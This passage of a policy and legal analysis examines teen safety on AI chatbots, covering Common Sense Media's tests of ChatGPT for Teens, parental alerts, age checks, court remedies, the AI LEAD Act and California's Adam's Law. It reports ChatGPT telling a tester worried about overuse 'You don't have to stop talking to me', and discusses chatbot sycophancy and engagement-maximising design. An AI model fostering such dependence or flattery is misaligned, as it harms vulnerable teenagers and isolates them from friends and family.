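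Common Sense Media tested the alerts the same month by sending messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Warnings took from 24 to more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account, and sometimes never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Even a day is far too slow for an emergency, and OpenAI now says it aims to notify parents within an hour of the message, after a staff member has reviewed it.

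In a separate assessment that month, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still judged them unsafe for the full range of mental health conditions that affect young people.

The most recent major test, published on 7 October 2026, covers ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT. It ran a set of tests in July and early August and repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after ChatGPT for Teens launched. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. The Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no control over its findings.

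Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that ChatGPT's answers in crises were generally shorter and had "better substance".

The alerts did much worse. Testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes conversations of 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so the Institute suspected they depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

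OpenAI offered another explanation, that alerts take several hours to become active after accounts are linked and the testers hadn't waited long enough. This could explain the Institute's pattern just as well, because the accounts with weeks of history had also had time for alerts to become active. But Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts. If he is right, OpenAI's explanation covers only some of the failures. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing when alerts became active on each test account and whether its staff ever saw the messages.

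Even an intended delay is a problem for some families, because a parent who links accounts out of worry about their child that night may reasonably assume the alerts are already working.

ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the Institute thought it should have. OpenAI answered that its own larger dataset showed under-18 users seeing crisis-line information more often during the test period. Both can be true, because an increase in referrals doesn't measure how many teenagers needed one and didn't get it.

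The test of age prediction is harder to interpret. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version "over many days", even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI said it deliberately relies on several signals and can take two weeks, so some of the tests may have ended too early. Testers may also use ChatGPT at different times and in different ways from real 13-year-olds. But few signals of age are clearer than a user repeatedly saying they are 13. Adults sometimes lie or joke about their age too, but OpenAI could apply the full teen protections immediately and let those adults correct the mistake. It promised something close to this in 2025.

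The Institute also found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend. When a tester said their "other friends" thought they talked to it too much, ChatGPT validated their feelings and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional dependence, even though it contains no romance and no claim to have feelings.

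## What a court order or a law would add

A report on court remedies that Jain co-wrote in 2026 recommends both parental controls and age checks. But she objects to letting the companies decide how these tools work, test them and judge the results. A court order or a law could take some of those decisions away from the companies.

### Later repairs and earlier injuries

A product liability claim concerns the product as it was when someone got hurt. OpenAI launched parental controls five months after Adam Raine died, too late to protect him, so the controls don't rebut his parents' claim.

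They could even help his parents at trial, but US courts limit their use as evidence. Jurors may think that if OpenAI could add parental controls within weeks of the lawsuit, it should have done so earlier. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, however, a plaintiff cannot use a safety measure that came after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. Otherwise, companies might put off repairs for fear that jurors would treat them as admissions of fault. A judge can still admit the evidence for other purposes, for example if the company disputes that a safer design was feasible.

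California's state courts, where the Raines sued, have a different rule. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code bars later repairs as proof of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that this bar does not cover strict product liability. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of one case. The Raines claim both negligence and strict liability, so their lawyers could probably cite the parental controls on the strict liability claims, with the judge telling jurors to disregard them on negligence. A family suing in federal court would generally face the stricter federal rule.

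Neither rule obliges a company to keep a repair in place. That requires an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). A voluntary repair can make an injunction harder to get, because the company can argue that there is nothing left to order. Federal courts are wary of this argument and generally require a defendant who voluntarily stops a practice to show that the practice won't resume.

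### The remedies report

Jain wrote the remedies report, *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), with seven co-authors from the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California and her own organisation. The group reviewed nearly 100 earlier court orders and settlements, including privacy, tobacco, opioid and police-reform cases, and discussed a draft with more than 60 people, including staff of state attorneys general, plaintiffs' lawyers and technology researchers. They don't mention any defence lawyers among the participants, so the report is best read as a well-researched proposal from the plaintiffs' side.

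They divide remedies into three categories:

- **Prevention** changes the product, by banning unsafe features or making the safer settings the default.
- **Mitigation** gives people tools to avoid or report harm, including parental controls.
- **Governance** changes how a company makes decisions and who checks them.

The authors want all three, but they acknowledge that mitigation is weak because it works only if a user or parent acts. Few people use such tools, and most keep the default settings. The authors therefore want minors to get chatbots without human-mimicking features by default.

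Governance remedies also change how a company is run. In the opioid settlements, several drug companies agreed to stop tying staff pay to the volume of opioids sold. A similar order could stop a chatbot company from paying bonuses for longer conversations with teenagers.

The report's central finding is that money alone rarely changes a company's conduct. This is an informed judgement based on the history of tobacco, pharmaceutical and e-cigarette litigation, not a measured effect, because the report includes no systematic comparison of companies that only paid with companies that also had to change their products. It is plausible because a rich company can treat damages as a cost of doing business. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, which is less than Meta's revenue for a single day.

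Larger payments are harder for companies to ignore. *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (Davy, September 2026) describes Meta's settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, which also imposed youth safety requirements. Chapman and colleagues recommend this combination of payments and requirements. But if Meta's conduct improves, it will be hard to tell whether the payment or the requirements caused the change.

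The authors want orders enforced through an independent monitor that could inspect a company's records, interview its employees, supervise audits and report to the court. The company would also have to publish key figures. The authors admit that detailed measurement requirements are better suited to action by attorneys general and regulators than to private lawsuits, because someone has to supervise compliance for years. This limits what Jain can expect from her own cases, most of which she brings for families.

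In Tech Justice Law's announcement of the report, Jain said remedies "cannot stop at consumer-facing interventions alone" and must also address how companies design and govern their products. She called for a move away from sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree) and designs that maximise engagement.

### How ChatGPT for Teens compares

Chapman and colleagues say the parental controls OpenAI already offers should start from safe defaults, so that parents don't have to find and switch on each protection. They say the company should also show that the controls work, for example by measuring whether they block what parents meant to block and whether parents understand them.

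For age assurance, the authors want several ways to prove age, strict limits on the data collected, and measurement of how often the system treats minors as adults and adults as minors. A company that counted only the minors treated as adults could look better by flagging more adults as minors. The authors also want other protections, because they accept that some minors will get around any age check.

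These are proposals for court orders, and OpenAI has no duty to follow them. The table compares them with what the company has disclosed about ChatGPT for Teens and what outside testers found.

| Proposed requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content protections on by default | Met | Recognised teenagers get them automatically and cannot turn them off themselves |
| No human-mimicking features by default | Partly met | OpenAI bars romance and claims of feelings, but testers found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend |
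| Limits on memory | Unmet in most places | Memory is on unless someone turns it off |
| Parental controls with measured results | Unknown | OpenAI has not published how many families link accounts or how often alerts fail |
| Deletion of age-check data | Met, according to OpenAI | Persona deletes selfies and identity documents within seven days |
| Measurement of both kinds of age error | Unknown | OpenAI has published neither rate |
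| Independent monitor with access to records | Unmet | Outside groups can test only the public product |

OpenAI does best at controlling what a teenager sees on the screen and worst at letting outsiders verify its protections. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, calls the protections "part of the baseline experience, not optional settings that users can turn off". That fairly describes the content protections for teenagers whom OpenAI recognises as such.

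OpenAI disputes that memory is a gap. In its August letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2026) called memory "integral" to a safe teen product because it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. OpenAI has a point, since a month of messages can reveal a problem that no single message shows. But it could let its safety systems use that history without letting the chatbot bring up a teenager's old confidences.

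A monitor would be most useful where OpenAI and its critics disagree about facts that only OpenAI can check, such as why Common Sense Media's testers received no alerts on newly linked accounts. A monitor with access to the company's records could settle that question.

### The AI LEAD Act

Jain's organisation also wants Congress to make it easier to sue AI companies. In October 2025, it endorsed the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would create a federal right to bring product liability claims over harm caused by AI (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

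The bill defines AI systems as products, so claims under the act would avoid the product-or-service dispute that took up so much of the Garcia case. Developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. They also could not enforce contract terms that waive a user's rights under the act, which matters because people rarely read the long terms of service for these products.

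The most contentious provision would make the act retroactive. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury, and that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. Families whose children have already been hurt would benefit, but companies would face liability under a statute that did not exist when they released their products.

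In Tech Justice Law Project's endorsement, Jain argued that a strong liability law gives companies a reason to think about safety while designing a product, not only after it has failed. The remedies report expresses doubt that money alone changes conduct. Both can be right if the threat of damages makes companies more careful before a launch, but a court order is needed to change a profitable product afterwards. The threat works only if damages are large and likely enough to outweigh what a company gains by launching early.

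The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* lists the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center among the bill's endorsers. Lawyers who sue AI companies would gain from a broader right to sue, though that doesn't make the bill a bad idea. In late August 2026, O'Leary was still referring to "the absence of federal action" on young people's safety. Any bill Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

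### California's Adam's Law

California moved faster, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The state Senate had passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July.

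The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by what a system can do rather than how a company markets it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. Companies that admit minors must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family. These measures address Jain's complaint about design much more closely than an ordinary content filter does. Conway did not settle in Garcia whether the First Amendment allows a state to regulate a chatbot's output in this way, so the question is still open.

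A company that identifies and excludes minors has far fewer duties, mainly to determine users' ages and explain how it does so. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors might therefore exempt a future owner from most of the law's requirements, but only if the age checks work.

Covered companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. For apps, they can mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. That signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the device, so a child who inherits a parent's old phone could appear to be an adult. For websites, Eichen and Leong expect the standard to come from regulations the state attorney general proposed in May, which reject self-declared ages. It is unclear whether OpenAI's age prediction, which can take two weeks, would meet that standard.

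The law could also force OpenAI to change ChatGPT's memory. Eichen and Leong say companies will have to disable lasting memory for children by default, while the law's sponsors describe "limitations" on it that only a parent can change. OpenAI says lawmakers tried to preserve "responsible uses of memory". How much OpenAI has to change may depend on how regulators and courts read that part of the law.

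The crisis rules are weaker than some coverage suggests. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong write that companies can choose either to notify a linked parent or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If Eichen and Leong are right, a company could comply during an imminent crisis without notifying a parent.

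### Audits and the right to sue

OpenAI supported the bill, including its independent audits, so it now accepts in principle that someone else should check its work. This narrows its dispute with Jain, who had asked the company to commit to independent testing less than two weeks before it wrote to Newsom, as So reported.

But the public may never see the audit results. According to the legislature's summary, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the final law lets the attorney general request an audit report only "for cause" and keeps that report confidential. An earlier version would have sent every report to the attorney general and required a public summary each year from 2028. The sponsors' press release still says that audit findings go to the attorney general, which fits the earlier version better than the final one. Parents would get more from the arrangement in Jain's report, in which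 a monitor answers to a court and the company must publish key figures.

Lawmakers also narrowed families' right to sue. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over certain violations, which the sponsors list as failures in crisis referrals, parental notices, default protections and the prevention of harmful outputs. A missed audit is not on that list, so public prosecutors would have to enforce the audits.

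According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cites Politico, lawmakers made the change on the Friday before the final vote. OpenAI's letter of support is dated the same day. Altman had reportedly tried to speak to Newsom that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. OpenAI's support came as the bill was becoming easier for companies to accept, but this doesn't show that OpenAI obtained the amendment.

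Lobbying is a wider problem with relying on laws instead of promises. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires companies to estimate users' ages, but many other states protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid checking closely.

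### The case for voluntary measures

The one clear advantage of voluntary measures over court orders and laws is speed. Garcia's case lasted almost 15 months and ended without a verdict. In that time, Character.AI built a teen model and then ended open-ended chat for minors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens more than ten months before California's main duties begin. A teenager already using a chatbot may benefit more from imperfect protection now than from better protection in 2027.

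Companies can also quickly change a voluntary measure that fails, while a detailed order may tie them to outdated technology. Chapman and colleagues accept part of this argument and recommend flexible orders on age assurance because the methods are still developing.

Companies have reason to act before a law passes because they can move faster, but their speed doesn't make the law unnecessary. A law would cover companies that nobody has sued and that have announced nothing. OpenAI and Character.AI introduced their measures while facing lawsuits, so their record doesn't show how quickly they would have acted without legal pressure.

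Private lawsuits may not produce the binding duties Jain wants either. Garcia's settlement left no public finding that the app was defective and no publicly known duty for the company to keep its protections. This is partly because lawyers represent their clients rather than the public, and clients decide whether to settle. A grieving family may reasonably prefer compensation and an end to the case to years of litigation for an order that would protect other people's children. Attorneys general are better placed to insist on public terms, as they did with Meta.

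The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has a different objection. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many bills copy ineffective ideas from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. She warns that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in the states could create a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and does little for children.

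Despite this disagreement, Ambrose and Jain both want transparency and useful parental controls, and Jain's report warns that age checks can invade privacy and shut people out. They differ over how much to leave to parents and industry. Few parents use parental controls, which is a strong reason not to rely on them, especially for teenagers whose parents don't know they use a chatbot. Ambrose's worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, but Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy both California and Colorado, so at least on this point the burden may be smaller than one would expect from the number of bills.

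Chapman and colleagues also concede that companies ordered to change their governance will have an incentive to satisfy the order's terms while sidelining the people meant to enforce it. They cite critics who say such orders can "simply create box-checking exercises", and they note that independent monitoring in police departments has had uneven results. They would therefore use governance remedies only alongside changes to the product.

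California's audits carry the same risk. According to the summary that CalMatters reproduces, an auditor must report whether a company has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. A company could follow its written policy on parental alerts and still send the alerts too late to help. To catch that, an auditor would have to run test conversations on linked accounts and record how many alerts reached a parent and how quickly.
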